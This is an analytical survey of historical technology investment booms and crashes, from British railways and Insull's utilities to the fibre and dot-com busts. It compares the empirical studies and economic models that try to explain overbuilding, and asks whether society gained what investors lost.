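| Recovery | About 6 years | Dividends still low after 10 years | 8 years for industry profits; never for many shareholders | Never for most shareholders | Some licences resold for 2% of their price after 10 years | 15 years (Nasdaq) |
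| Who ended up with the assets | Original shareholders | Original shareholders | Reorganised and independent utilities | Buyers of bankrupt carriers, then big phone companies | Mostly the original bidders | Surviving companies and their buyers |

The railways of the 1830s are the only case in which the typical shareholder who held on did well within ten years. The main difference between them and the railways of the 1840s was revenue. Careful budgeting and financing do not explain the result, since the 1830s lines overran their budgets by more than the 1840s lines did, and shareholders paid for most of the track in both decades.

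Promoters in the 1830s promised a return of about 10%, so construction costs could double and investors would still earn more than the 3% that government bonds paid. The traffic takers of the 1840s forecast only about 7%. A 75% cost overrun would reduce that to 4%. If running costs took a constant share of revenue, a revenue shortfall of a third would reduce it further to 2.7%, less than the bonds paid.

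### What survivors had in common

Debt affected who kept the assets more than whether the assets were profitable. British railway shareholders lost heavily in the 1840s but still owned the railways afterwards, because Parliament had limited borrowing. American railways had no such limit. According to Fortune (2026), their network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and bonds paid for more than three quarters of the construction boom. When revenue fell, many companies could not pay their interest and went bankrupt. The country had three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896.

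Companies that survived usually had other income from existing customers. The local telephone companies collected monthly phone bills, Insull's operating companies sold electricity to households, and Cisco had a profitable business and no long-term debt. Others raised enough money to last through the downturn. Amazon sold its convertible bonds a month before the Nasdaq peaked, and Level 3 found new backers in 2002, when most carriers could not.

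Neither advantage was enough by itself. WorldCom had millions of telephone customers and still failed, because their payments couldn't cover its costs and debts. A company's survival also did little to help investors who had bought its shares at the peak, as happened with Level 3 and Cisco.

These common features come from looking back at a few well-known companies. A proper test would also count the companies that had steady customers or plenty of cash and failed anyway.

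### Technologies with and without bubbles

The six episodes have a similar weakness, since most are famous because they crashed. Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid this problem by taking their 58 innovations from the literature on long-wave theory, the idea that major inventions drive economic cycles lasting several decades.

For each innovation, they read histories and old newspapers to find out what investors had believed and how companies expected to make money, and traced share prices where they could. They then applied the resulting theory, unchanged, to 30 more recent technologies, including personal computers, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

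Some important technologies never set off a bubble. Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. They found no boom and bust in polyester or the laser either. They argue that four factors make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** Early radio offered several kinds of company to bet on, each with its own hopeful story. The telephone offered less choice once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents.
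- **Pure-play companies.** These are listed firms whose value depends almost wholly on one new technology. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Goldfarb contrasts Tesla with Ford, whose shareholders are buying much more than an electric car business.
- **A persuasive story.** Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 preceded a wave of 127 share offerings by airlines and aircraft companies. It was harder to tell an exciting story about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic.
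- **Novice investors.** People who use a product may think they understand how its maker will earn money, especially if they have never lived through a crash.

Goldfarb and Kirsch do not claim that a bubble requires all four factors or that all four together guarantee one. Some technologies they ranked as likely to have a bubble never had one.

Their comparison of Cleveland and London shows that investors can have very different experiences with the same technology. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps. Wealthy local people financed his company and rarely traded its shares, so the public had little chance to speculate. In London, Brush's British partner sold local rights to a series of new companies, whose shares were much easier to buy. Traders there settled their accounts once a fortnight, so they could buy shares they could not afford and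 hope to sell them before payment was due. In May 1882 shares in the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

Investors in both cities were right that electric light was useful. The way people traded shares may not explain the whole difference between the cities, because London also had different laws and powerful gas companies.

### Deciding what was a bubble

Telephone shares show how much judgement this kind of study requires. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe how Bell's company struggled to sell $100 shares for $50 in mid-1879. Western Union, the telegraph company, then agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months the last of the shares sold for $600. The rise could have been speculation or a sensible response to losing a dangerous competitor.

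Goldfarb and Kirsch had to build their own index of later prices from Boston newspapers. The shares doubled from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, and later recovered to between $200 and $230. They classify this as a milder boom and bust than radio's, but another researcher could reasonably classify it differently.

The Radio Corporation of America is a much clearer case. Its shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929 and fell to $15 in 1932. Investors who bought at the peak were right about radio, but even with dividends included, they did not break even until the 1960s, when the company was earning most of its money from television.

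A more serious problem is that two of the four factors Goldfarb and Kirsch use to predict a bubble, novice investors and an identifiable story, are also part of their definition of one. Part of the connection between the factors and bubbles is therefore true by definition. A fairer test would check whether the factors predict every boom and bust, including those without novices.

The list of major innovations also reflects hindsight, because most inventions people remember as major are ones that succeeded. The list does include the Wankel rotary engine, which never replaced the piston engine in most cars. But investors who backed failed technologies are largely missing, so it is hard to say how much a correct adoption forecast helped.

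### Gildea's count of build-out booms

A much larger study by William Gildea, described in Warren and Gildea (2026), *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, concentrates on technologies that needed physical construction. He examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 build-out booms. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. A share that has lost 58% must rise by 138% to regain its old price, which takes nearly 13 years at 7% a year.

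Warren and Gildea do not define a boom or a bust in the article, so it is unclear how small a fall could count as a bust. But if the median fall of 58% covers all the busts, half of them brought falls at least that large, and those make up about 37% of all the booms. That is a high rate of serious losses, even if some of the other busts were fairly mild.

The share of booms that end in a crash depends just as much on how a boom is defined. American electric utilities expanded about in line with sales in the 1920s, before the holding companies that controlled them collapsed. Researchers might count this as a build-out boom that ended in a bust, or as ordinary growth followed by a failure of financing. If researchers tend to notice a boom because it ended badly, they will overestimate the share that ended badly.

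Warren and Gildea also write that companies in past busts built ahead of demand from paying customers, which they think AI companies have not yet done. The electric holding companies are at least a partial exception to this pattern, since their debts did more damage than any spare capacity.

### What happens after an industry's shares double

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (*Bubbles for Fama*, 2018) used fixed rules to reduce the role of judgement. They searched American share prices from 1928 to 2012 for industries that had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more that began and ended within the next two years.

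Forty run-ups met these rules, and 21 of them crashed. In 31 other countries, 53 of 107 run-ups crashed. Over any two years, the average American industry has only a 14% chance of such a crash. The risk rises with the size of the run-up, from 20% after a gain of 50% to 80% after a gain of 150%, although only 15 American run-ups were that large.

Someone who bought into all 40 industries as soon as they qualified would still have roughly broken even over two years. The 21 that crashed returned an average of −42%, while the other 19 returned 46%. These results partly support Eugene Fama's argument that a sharp rise in prices does not predict poor returns, but they also show that it predicts a greater risk of a crash.

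The peak was hard to time even for people who correctly predicted a crash. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the industry qualified. Three of those cases show how much this varied.

| Industry | Met the rule | Months to peak | Further rise | Largest fall within two years | Return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | July 1929 | 2 | 11% | 53% | −45% |
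| Computer hardware | March 1999 | 17 | 113% | 68% | −32% |
| Computer software | March 1999 | 11 | 59% | 60% | −36% |

An investor who sold computer hardware shares in March 1999 avoided a 32% loss over the next two years, but the price more than doubled before it fell.

The same industries also boomed without crashing. Software companies met the rule in 1978 and 1992, and aircraft makers met it four times between 1939 and 1976, all without a crash within two years. Healthcare shares met it in April 1978, rose by more than 65% a year on average over the next three years, and had no serious fall until 1981. People who remember only the software crash of 2000 would overestimate how often software booms end in a crash.

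Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups were more likely to crash if prices had become more volatile, the rise had accelerated, companies were issuing many new shares, or young companies' shares had risen more than older ones'. In the United States, sales growth did not predict which run-ups would crash, but it had some predictive value abroad.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended this work to 2024 and repeated it on American industries from 1871 to 1938. They found 48 booms in the newer data and 52 in the older. In both, prices were flat on average after a boom.

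Goetzmann and colleagues find that both another boom and a crash become more likely after an industry's shares double in a year, because such industries are volatile. Greenwood and colleagues instead find that further booms become somewhat less likely as run-ups get larger. Part of the disagreement may come from how Greenwood and colleagues count booms and crashes. They count a 40% fall at any time in the two years after a run-up as a crash, but a 40% gain as a boom only if it remains at the end of that period. Computer hardware's further rise of 113% therefore does not count as a boom.

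Crashes look much rarer in studies of whole stock markets. In an earlier study of markets around the world, Goetzmann found that a market that had doubled in a year, after inflation, had a 17.2% chance of halving within five years. Goetzmann and colleagues also found 394 overlapping three-year periods in which the American market as a whole rose by at least 50%. After 50 of them, it lost the entire gain within five years.

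| Sample | Boom | Crash | Share of booms that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology build-outs over three centuries | Not defined | Not defined | about 75% |
| American industries, 1928–2012 | Shares doubled in two years | 40% fall within two years | 53% |
| Industries in 31 other countries, 1987–2012 | Shares doubled in two years | 40% fall within two years | 50% |
| National markets since the early 1900s | Market doubled in one year | Market halved within five years | 17% |
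| The American market, 1792–2024 | 50% rise in three years | Entire gain lost within five years | 13% |

The two lowest figures are for national markets, where some industries can do well while others crash, so they are a poor guide for someone investing in one new technology. The industry figures are closer, but they are not a crash rate for technology either, because the 40 American run-ups include tobacco, restaurants and coal. Gildea's sample fits the question best, but its rules are the least clear.

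Many of the industry booms also happened together, so the samples contain fewer independent episodes than industries, and the crash rate cannot be estimated more precisely than "about half." Eight of the 21 American crashes belong to two events, the boom of 1928–29 and the dot-com boom. Of the 19 run-ups that did not crash, nine began in either 1965–67 or October 1992. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their statistics for industries that boomed in the same year, but the adjustment does not add independent episodes.

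Greenwood and colleagues' data omit some losses because they included only industries with at least ten listed companies. This excludes many technologies while most of their companies are small or private. An industry index also doesn't show how individual firms did. Utility shares fell 53% in the two years after July 1929, but many of Insull's shareholders eventually lost everything. Share prices don't measure the losses of lenders, who financed most of the American railway boom and many of the fibre networks.

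The count can also leave out slow declines. An industry that lost 20% a year would be down 36% after two years, too small a fall to qualify as a crash.

### Has anyone tested adoption forecasts against losses?

None of these studies compares the accuracy of adoption forecasts with investors' losses. The closest evidence is from Greenwood and colleagues, whose results suggest that American industries with fast sales growth were about as likely to crash as those with slower growth. But sales growth measures what customers had already bought when the run-up qualified for the study, so it doesn't show whether sales met investors' expectations. For example, 30% growth would have disappointed investors who expected 60%.

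A direct test would need adoption forecasts written before each boom and the later returns on shares and debt, for technologies that failed as well as those that spread.

The six episodes in the first table are too few for such a test, but they do rule out the idea that investors are safe whenever usage meets the forecast. Usage matched or exceeded the forecasts for both the 1830s railways and the internet, but railway investors who held on recovered much faster than internet investors who did the same.

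## Why investment overshoots: the main explanations

Many explanations of overbuilding begin with a mistake that investors shared, but Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004) showed in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* that overbuilding doesn't require one. In their model, an industry overbuilds and its share prices collapse even though every investor is rational and demand never falls.

### Building until the market is full

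Suppose z customers each want one unit of a service and will pay a price of p for it. The number z is fixed, but companies can discover it only by building. As long as the industry's total capacity, k, is below z, every unit sells. Once k exceeds z, the price falls to zero, investment stops and existing capacity becomes worthless. To keep the algebra simple, Barbarino and Jovanovic also assume that capacity costs nothing to run and never wears out.

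Before the crash, the value of one unit of capacity, which is also its price on the stock market, is:

v(t) = p + C(n(t))

Here n(t) is the capacity the industry adds in year t, and C(n(t)) is the cost of adding one unit. An existing unit earns p this year. A unit started now earns nothing until next year, but after that it is equivalent to an existing one. An existing unit is therefore worth p more than a new one costs.

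A second equation determines how much companies build:

C(n(t)) = β · v(t+1) · [1 − F(k(t+1))] / [1 − F(k(t))]

The discount factor β is today's value of a dollar received next year. F(k) is the probability investors initially assigned to the market being no larger than k, so 1 − F(k) is the probability they assigned to it being larger. The fraction is the probability that the market can absorb next year's capacity, given that it has absorbed this year's. Companies keep building until the cost of a new unit equals what it will be worth next year, discounted and multiplied by the probability that it will be worth anything.

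Suppose each unit earns $1 a year and β is 0.9. If investors think the market has a 95% chance of surviving each year, a unit is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or $6.90. If they raise their estimate to 99%, the unit's price rises by a third, to $9.17, although it still earns $1 a year.

Investors become more optimistic in this way if the hazard rate declines. The hazard rate is the chance that the market's limit lies just beyond its present size, given that companies have not reached it yet. In the published version of their paper, Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007) justify a declining rate by supposing that most new markets stay small and only a few become large. A product with a thousand customers may already have found nearly everyone who wants it, but one with ten million clearly has a large market and may well find another thousand. Each successful expansion therefore makes the market look safer,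 and share prices peak just before the expansion that fails.

Greater optimism raises share prices only if building costs rise with the amount of building. If suppliers could deliver any amount of equipment at the same cost, companies would respond to the optimism by building more until existing capacity was worth no more than before.

Barbarino and Jovanovic illustrate the model with a Pareto distribution, in which small markets are common and enormous ones are rare but possible. They had no data on the sizes of markets, and chose this distribution partly because it describes the sizes of cities and companies well. The chance that the market can absorb an expansion from k to a larger capacity k′ is then (k/k′)^ρ. They estimated ρ at 0.57 for American telecom, which gives these risks:

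| Expansion | Chance of overshooting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 33% |

The hazard rate declines when each expansion is a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Adding 10 units to a capacity of 100 carries a 5% risk of overshooting, while adding 10 units to a capacity of 400 carries a 1.4% risk. These risks accumulate, so an industry that tries to grow tenfold has a 73% chance of overshooting at some point, however slowly it builds.

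### How well the model fits telecom

Barbarino and Jovanovic compared their model with data on American telecom companies from 1972 to 1999. They set β at 0.9 and chose the other parameters to match the average price-earnings ratio (almost 18), the growth of the Nasdaq's telecom index (about 6% a year) and the growth of telecom sales. The model produces a long rise in share prices before a sudden crash. But its early growth is too fast in two of the three series they plotted, and its growth in the late 1990s, when companies were laying most of the fibre, is too slow in all three.

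Matching a few averages is a weak test. Barbarino and Jovanovic also used sales to measure capacity. The two are equal in the model, where companies sell everything they can produce until the crash, but real carriers had far more capacity than they sold, so sales figures leave out most of the spare fibre. The comparison stops before the crash because the model would value every telecom share at zero afterwards, whereas the established local telephone companies remained fairly stable.

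The calibration also has problems. With β at 0.9, a share in the model can never be worth more than ten times its earnings, yet Barbarino and Jovanovic matched the model to an average price-earnings ratio of almost 18. The inputs printed in the 2004 paper also imply that the market had about a 99% chance of surviving each year, but the estimate of ρ uses 96%. At 99%, ρ would be roughly 0.15, and a 10% expansion would carry a risk of about 1.4% instead of 5%. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate how the model works but are not reliable estimates of the risk that telecom companies took.

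The paper concludes that telecom capacity grew too slowly. When one company builds capacity and finds customers, the others learn that the market is at least that large, and when it finds none, they learn to stop. The builder pays for this information but earns nothing from the companies that use it, so companies test the market more slowly than would be best for everyone. By this reasoning, telecom companies should have built faster and the crash should have come sooner.

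That conclusion holds only if companies have no way to learn about demand except by building. Fibre companies could have learned how fast traffic was growing from Coffman and Odlyzko's published estimate, at a much lower cost. Faster building would mostly have meant more fibre along the same routes.

The model does explain how prices could collapse while demand remained, as happened to the carriers, and why their suppliers crashed with them. Equipment makers earn money from new capacity, so their revenue disappears when expansion stops, even if customers keep using everything already built. Barbarino and Jovanovic show that a supplier that also sells to other industries loses less.

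The model's timing fits Britain's railways poorly. In the model, share prices fall when capacity exceeds demand, but British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, when revenue per mile was at its highest and most of the new lines had not been built. Investors began selling years before the lines opened and their low earnings became clear.

### Growth that stops without warning

Barbarino and Jovanovic built on earlier models by the economists Joseph Zeira and Rafael Rob. Zeira's *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (1997) starts with a share whose dividend grows until an unknown date and then stays level. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the dividend is growing by 20% a year. Growth could end at any moment, and investors expect it to last another five years on average. Zeira's formula values the share at 30 times its dividend while growth continues and 10 times once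 it stops. The price therefore falls by two thirds when growth stops, even though the dividend has not fallen.

Zeira then applies the same idea to a whole economy. New technology raises how much capital companies can use productively, but nobody knows the new limit until companies reach it. In another version, buying shares becomes cheaper or easier, and nobody knows how many new investors will enter the stock market. While new investors keep arriving, prices rise and companies expand.

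Chile liberalised its financial markets from 1974. After allowing for inflation, share prices there rose about tenfold between the end of 1975 and June 1980, then lost 60% by early 1983, which still left them four times as high as at the start. Zeira's model predicts that prices will stay above their starting level after such a crash, because part of the growth was real. The Nasdaq also kept some of its gains from the early 1990s after the dot-com crash. Shares in Britain's established railways did not, because their dividends fell instead of levelling off.

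Zeira's other examples include the American crashes of 1929 and 1987 and the Japanese crash of the early 1990s. He chose episodes that had both a boom and a crash, so they cannot show how often an expansion of unknown size ends in a crash. He also accepts that mass psychology can enlarge both the boom and the crash.

A related model may help explain why prices fall faster than they rise. *Slow Boom, Sudden Crash* (2005) starts from the fact that a busy economy produces more public information than a slow one. If conditions change during a boom, investors find out quickly and prices drop at once. During a slump there is less to observe, so investors regain confidence gradually.

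### When adoption itself lowers share prices

Pástor and Veronesi argued in their work on the Nasdaq that uncertainty about profits could justify very high share prices. Their later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), proposes that shares in a new technology can fall because the technology is succeeding.

At first, only a few small companies use the technology. If it disappoints, most people lose little, and investors can limit their risk by holding many other shares, so they don't demand an especially high return. As evidence grows that the technology works, the rest of the economy becomes more likely to adopt it. Everyone's income then depends on how well it works, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares. They therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for shares.

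Good news about the technology therefore raises share prices by raising expected profits, but it also lowers them by making widespread adoption more likely, which raises the return that investors require. Suppose a company's dividend will be $1 next year and then grow by 3% a year. At a required return of 8%, a share is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.03), or $20. If good news raises the dividend to $1.20 but also raises the required return to 11%, the share is worth $15, and its owners have lost a quarter of their money even though they were right about the technology.

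In Pástor and Veronesi's simulations, a new technology starts with about a 2% chance of widespread adoption. In the runs where adoption happens, share prices on average rise steeply relative to book value and then fall. But across all 50,000 runs, investors earn the return they expected. The pattern looks like a bubble only because people study the technologies that succeeded.

The main evidence comes from beta, a measure of how strongly one group of shares moves with others. Shares with a beta of 2 typically move by 2% when the others move by 1%. The beta of Nasdaq shares, measured against shares on the older exchanges, rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Shares on Nasdaq and the older exchanges also became more volatile, and American productivity growth accelerated after 2002. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the probability of widespread internet adoption had reached 100% by then.

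They found a similar pattern in American railways before the Civil War. The railways' beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%, even though the network more than tripled in length during the 1850s. The early data are thin, since no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway shares. There was also a banking panic in 1857, though share prices had begun to fall before it.

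Pástor and Veronesi partly use share prices to decide when adoption became certain, so the matching dates are unsurprising. Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the model using the original code and found that, with the original settings, share prices fall only if adoption is an all-or-nothing decision made on a fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can turn a likely rejection into a likely adoption, so risk jumps and prices drop. If adoption can happen at any time, good news brings the expected date only a little closer, so risk rises gradually and share prices keep climbing.

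Pástor and Veronesi reported that flexible timing made little difference. But for the version with flexible timing, they plotted the ratio of share price to book value, which can fall while the price rises if book value grows faster.

Gutierrez and Ready also looked at profits. If rising risk caused the dot-com crash, profits should still have been improving when share prices turned down, but profits and prices fell together. AI shares do not show the predicted pattern either, since their prices and profits rose together from late 2022 to the end of 2025 as adoption spread. The AI evidence is less conclusive because nobody can observe the probability of adoption. Rising risk may have made shares more volatile in 2000–02, but it looks like a poor explanation of the crash.

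Even the original model would not explain overbuilding, because in it the economy invests only a negligible amount of capital in the technology before adopting it. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this, noting that companies clearly invested too much in internet infrastructure in the 1990s and that irrational behaviour may have contributed.

### Rivals who ignore each other's losses

Competition can produce too much capacity even when everyone knows how large the market is. Suppose one undersea cable brings in $100m a year and costs $40m a year, including the cost of capital. A second company can build an identical cable. Competition would reduce total revenue to $90m a year with two cables and $80m with three.

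| Cables | Combined revenue | Revenue per cable | Profit per cable | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $100m | $60m | $60m |
| 2 | $90m | $45m | $5m | $10m |
| 3 | $80m | $27m | −$13m | −$40m |

The second company gains $5m a year by building, so it builds. It ignores the $55m that the first company loses. A single company deciding for the whole market would have built only one cable, although customers would then have paid more.

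This kind of rivalry should lead to low profits rather than losses, because the third company stays out if it foresees the result. The companies lose money only if too many build at once without knowing one another's plans, or if they misjudge how many others will build. Something close to this happened to Global Crossing and to the British railways of the 1840s.

The explanation fits Insull's holding companies less well, because his operating companies faced little direct competition for customers. It is also incomplete for the railways. Parliament's lists of approved lines were public, so investors could have counted the rival schemes. Rivalry explains their losses only if they also had some reason not to look or not to care.

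DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007), in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, offer a reason why investors might put money into a risky technology even if they expect it to lose money on average. In their model, people worry about falling behind others because they will later compete with them for scarce goods.

An investment that loses money on average can still insure people against being priced out when others get rich. For example, someone with $600,000 may want to buy a house in a few years. Investing in a new technology has a 10% chance of returning eight times the money and a 90% chance of losing it all, an average loss of 20%. If the technology fails, the house will cost $500,000. If it succeeds, newly rich neighbours will bid the price up to $900,000, which the buyer cannot afford without having invested. Investing $50,000 would leave the buyer with $550,000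 if the technology fails and $950,000 if it succeeds, enough for the house either way.

According to DeMarzo and colleagues, overinvestment increases with the risk of the technology, which would help explain why very uncertain technologies attract so much money. The established phone companies that bid for 3G licences had a motive similar to that of investors trying to keep up with richer neighbours, but they were protecting a business, since a company without a licence might have lost its existing customers.

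Nobody can observe what return investors expected, but many who bought railway shares in 1845 hoped for dividends of 10%. If they had bought the shares as insurance against falling behind, they might have accepted an expected loss. Fear of falling behind may have added to demand, but most railway investors seem to have thought they were making a good investment.

### Mistakes that look like agreement

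Odlyzko's account of the railway mania and the fibre boom depends much more on errors that many investors shared. Such errors are especially dangerous if investors treat each other's decisions as independent evidence.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and ten investors each have a piece of information that is right 60% of the time. Eight have favourable information and invest. The other two have unfavourable information and do not. If all ten pieces of information are independent, the technology is 92% likely to be good. But if the eight investors all relied on the same report, there is one favourable piece of information against two unfavourable ones, and the probability falls to 40%. An outsider who sees eight companies building fibre cannot easily tell whether they made eight separate forecasts or all used UUNet's.

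*Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) extends this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. Each investor has some private information about a new technology and also watches how much others invest. If the early information happens to be too favourable, investment rises. Investors take the rise as further evidence that the technology is good and invest more, until they have learned enough to see the mistake.

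In the model, a boom of this kind ends in a bust when the technology turns out to be unproductive. The internet and optical fibre were very productive, so the model does not fit them directly. It fits better if investors misjudged a business strategy, such as the dot-coms' attempt to "get big fast".

Companies and investors can also mislead each other. In *Beauty Contests and Irrational Exuberance*, Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan describe how investors judge whether a new opportunity is profitable partly by how much companies spend on it, while companies judge it partly by their share prices, so an error in either affects the other. The new local telecom carriers came close to this, since spending more raised their share prices, and higher share prices helped them borrow and spend more.

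Shared error explains the fibre boom better than any of the other explanations, because the error was enormous and is documented. But many experienced network engineers and hedge funds knew better. They had little reason to speak up or, given the limits on short selling, to bet against the boom. The 3G auctions are harder to explain this way, because many of the bidders' assumptions seemed reasonable to independent analysts at the time. It is easy to call a belief a shared error after prices have fallen, so researchers who use this explanation need to show that people could have known better, as coach-tax records show for the railways.

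### Perez's installation and deployment periods

The economist Carlota Perez regards overbuilding as one stage in a much longer cycle. Pástor and Veronesi cite her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, as an example of the view that irrational markets cause technology bubbles. But Perez also argues that bubbles help spread the technology.

Carlota Perez identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each of which took roughly half a century to spread. In her account, each begins with an installation period, when financiers put money into new companies and infrastructure, increasingly in the hope of quick gains from rising share prices. The period ends in a frenzy and a crash. Governments and businesses then change their rules and habits, and the deployment period begins. Companies across the economy can now use the infrastructure already in place, and growth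 becomes steadier.

Britain's railways after the 1840s fit this sequence fairly well, since the lines carried growing traffic for decades after the crash. The internet's spread after 2000 also broadly fits, though carriers appear never to have used much of the fibre they laid during the boom.

American electric utilities fit Perez's scheme less neatly. Perez places electricity in a revolution that began in the 1870s, and the crash of 1929 in the later one based on cars, oil and mass production. By that dating, electricity should have been long past its installation period when Insull's group collapsed. Railways also fit poorly, because Britain and the United States each had more than one railway boom and bust, while the scheme has one main turning point for each revolution.

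Critics of theories about long economic cycles object that there are very few cycles to study and that historians can choose the dates to suit the theory. With the internet, for example, the dot-com crash of 2000 looked like the turning point, but the financial crisis of 2008 had a much larger effect on regulation. Perez later treated both as parts of a single turning point. That reading may be fair, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

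Some technologies also spread without a frenzy, as Goldfarb and Kirsch's examples of polyester and the laser show. Even where Perez's sequence is right, neither period has a fixed length, so an investor who accepted her theory during a boom would still not have known when to sell.

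## Whether society gained what investors lost

Perez and several other writers think a bubble can leave an economy better off even though it ruins investors. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has made a similar case for what he calls industrial bubbles. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) gives the usual railway version of the argument, in which some investors lost their money but Britain got its railways.

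The railways Britain was left with do not prove that society gained, because the labour and materials used to build them had other uses. The hypothetical network cost $1,000m and turned out to be worth $250m, so society breaks even only if users receive at least $750m of benefit beyond what they pay. Falls in share prices are a poor measure of the cost, because they partly reverse gains that existed only on paper.

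### Why investors may build too little

The argument for productive bubbles starts with imitation. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold profits only until others copy the method and gold becomes cheap. Investors who expect such copying will not fund some inventions that would be worth far more to the public than they cost.

Infrastructure owners have a similar problem even without imitators. Railroads charged by weight and distance, electric utilities by the kilowatt-hour and telecom carriers by bandwidth. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that none could claim a share of the extra profit a farm or factory earned by using the network, partly because they could not see which customers were gaining most.

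Suppose a railway costs $100m and brings the public $40m of benefits a year, of which the owners can collect $8m. At a discount rate of 10%, the line is worth $80m to its owners, so sensible investors won't build it. In a mania, investors expect to collect $12m a year, value the line at $120m and build it. They lose $20m, but everyone else gains benefits worth $320m.

In *Kindleberger Cycles*, Morck (2021) uses this idea to explain why manias keep happening. He reports that corporate research and development typically returns 10% to 15% a year to the company and well over 40% to the economy. Patents and subsidies are supposed to close the gap, but he thinks they work poorly. Because nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology in advance, investors copy people who seem to be succeeding and put in large sums, which they lose in the crash. Economies with mania-prone stock markets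 may still grow faster than others. Morck points out that such markets financed early industrialisation in all the large rich economies, but this is weak evidence because those countries had much else in common.

William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, gives governments a larger role. In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), he argues that states pay for early research and speculators pay to put the results into use, because both will spend money without a reliable estimate of the return. He considers a bubble productive if it leaves useful technology behind, and less harmful if it stays in the stock market and doesn't spread to the banks.

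Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, find that the social benefits of research are many times larger than its costs, even after allowing for the gains companies make by taking their rivals' customers. But an average return is a poor guide to the return on the last dollar spent in a mania. In the data Morck uses, the social return on American companies' research fell from the mid-1990s as capital poured in, though it remained high. A research result also differs from a cable because other companies can use it without paying to create it again, while a second cable on the same route costs about as much as the first.

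### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value the innovating companies keep, counting only profits above the normal return for investing money and taking risks. In his model, an innovation reduces the cost of producing something. At first, the company keeps part of the saving and passes the rest to customers through lower prices. Its share shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the idea. Nordhaus applied the model to American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001.

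Two versions of his result are in circulation. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives 2.2%, from a 2004 paper, while Harford gives 3.7%. The higher figure appears to come from the 2005 revision, Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*. A simplified formula shows how both could be right on their own assumptions:

Share kept = a × r/(r + d)

Here a is the share of the benefit that the innovator keeps at first, d is the annual rate at which that share shrinks, and r is the discount rate. The formula assumes that the total benefit stays the same forever. In the 2004 version, a is 7% and d is about 20%. With a discount rate of 9%, the innovator keeps 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or 2.2%.

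Buteau's summary of the 2005 version gives an initial share of around 10%, falling to 1.6% after ten years. If the share shrinks continuously at 20% a year, 1.6% after ten years implies an initial share of nearly 12%. Putting 12% into the formula gives 3.7%. Nordhaus therefore probably raised his estimate of the initial share and changed little else.

Nordhaus used the result to explain the dot-com boom. According to NBER, he calculated that if the new technology companies had kept 90% of the gains from a jump in their productivity, it could have justified a $6tn rise in their value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. He blames the bubble on investors who made the same mistake as an alchemist who expects gold to stay scarce after learning to make it.

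If innovators kept 3.7% of the benefits of their innovations, as Nordhaus estimated, everyone else received 26 times as much as they did. This doesn't prove that ordinary investors build too little. Nordhaus left out normal returns, so a company could keep a tiny share of the benefits and still be a good investment. His estimate is also for innovators, whereas many railway companies and fibre carriers bought their technology from other firms.

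### What the Union Pacific earned

The Union Pacific built the eastern part of the first railroad to America's Pacific coast, completed in 1869, and the Central Pacific built the western part. The federal government gave both companies land and loans. In 1960 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what the Union Pacific had earned for its owners and for society. In *Rates of Return for Land-Grant Railroads*, Mercer (1970) criticised Fogel's method and made similar estimates for the Central Pacific and its affiliated lines.

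| Railroad | Estimate by | Private return without land grants | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, 1870–79 | Fogel | 11.6% | 29.9% |
| Central Pacific system, to 1889 | Mercer | 12.9% | 24.1% (range 12.7% to 35.2%) |

Fogel estimated the private return by dividing the railroad's net earnings each year by the total spent on construction up to then, and averaging the results over the decade. For the social return, he added the gains of farmers and other producers near the line, which he inferred from land values. On his figures, the owners received about two fifths of the social return. That share is much larger than Nordhaus's few percent, but Fogel's private return includes the normal return on capital, which Nordhaus's figure excludes.

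Mercer objected that Fogel had left out the gains to passengers and to people who shipped goods across the country, which lowered his estimate of the social return. Leaving out the public cost of federal loans on which the railroads did not pay the full interest each year raised the estimate.

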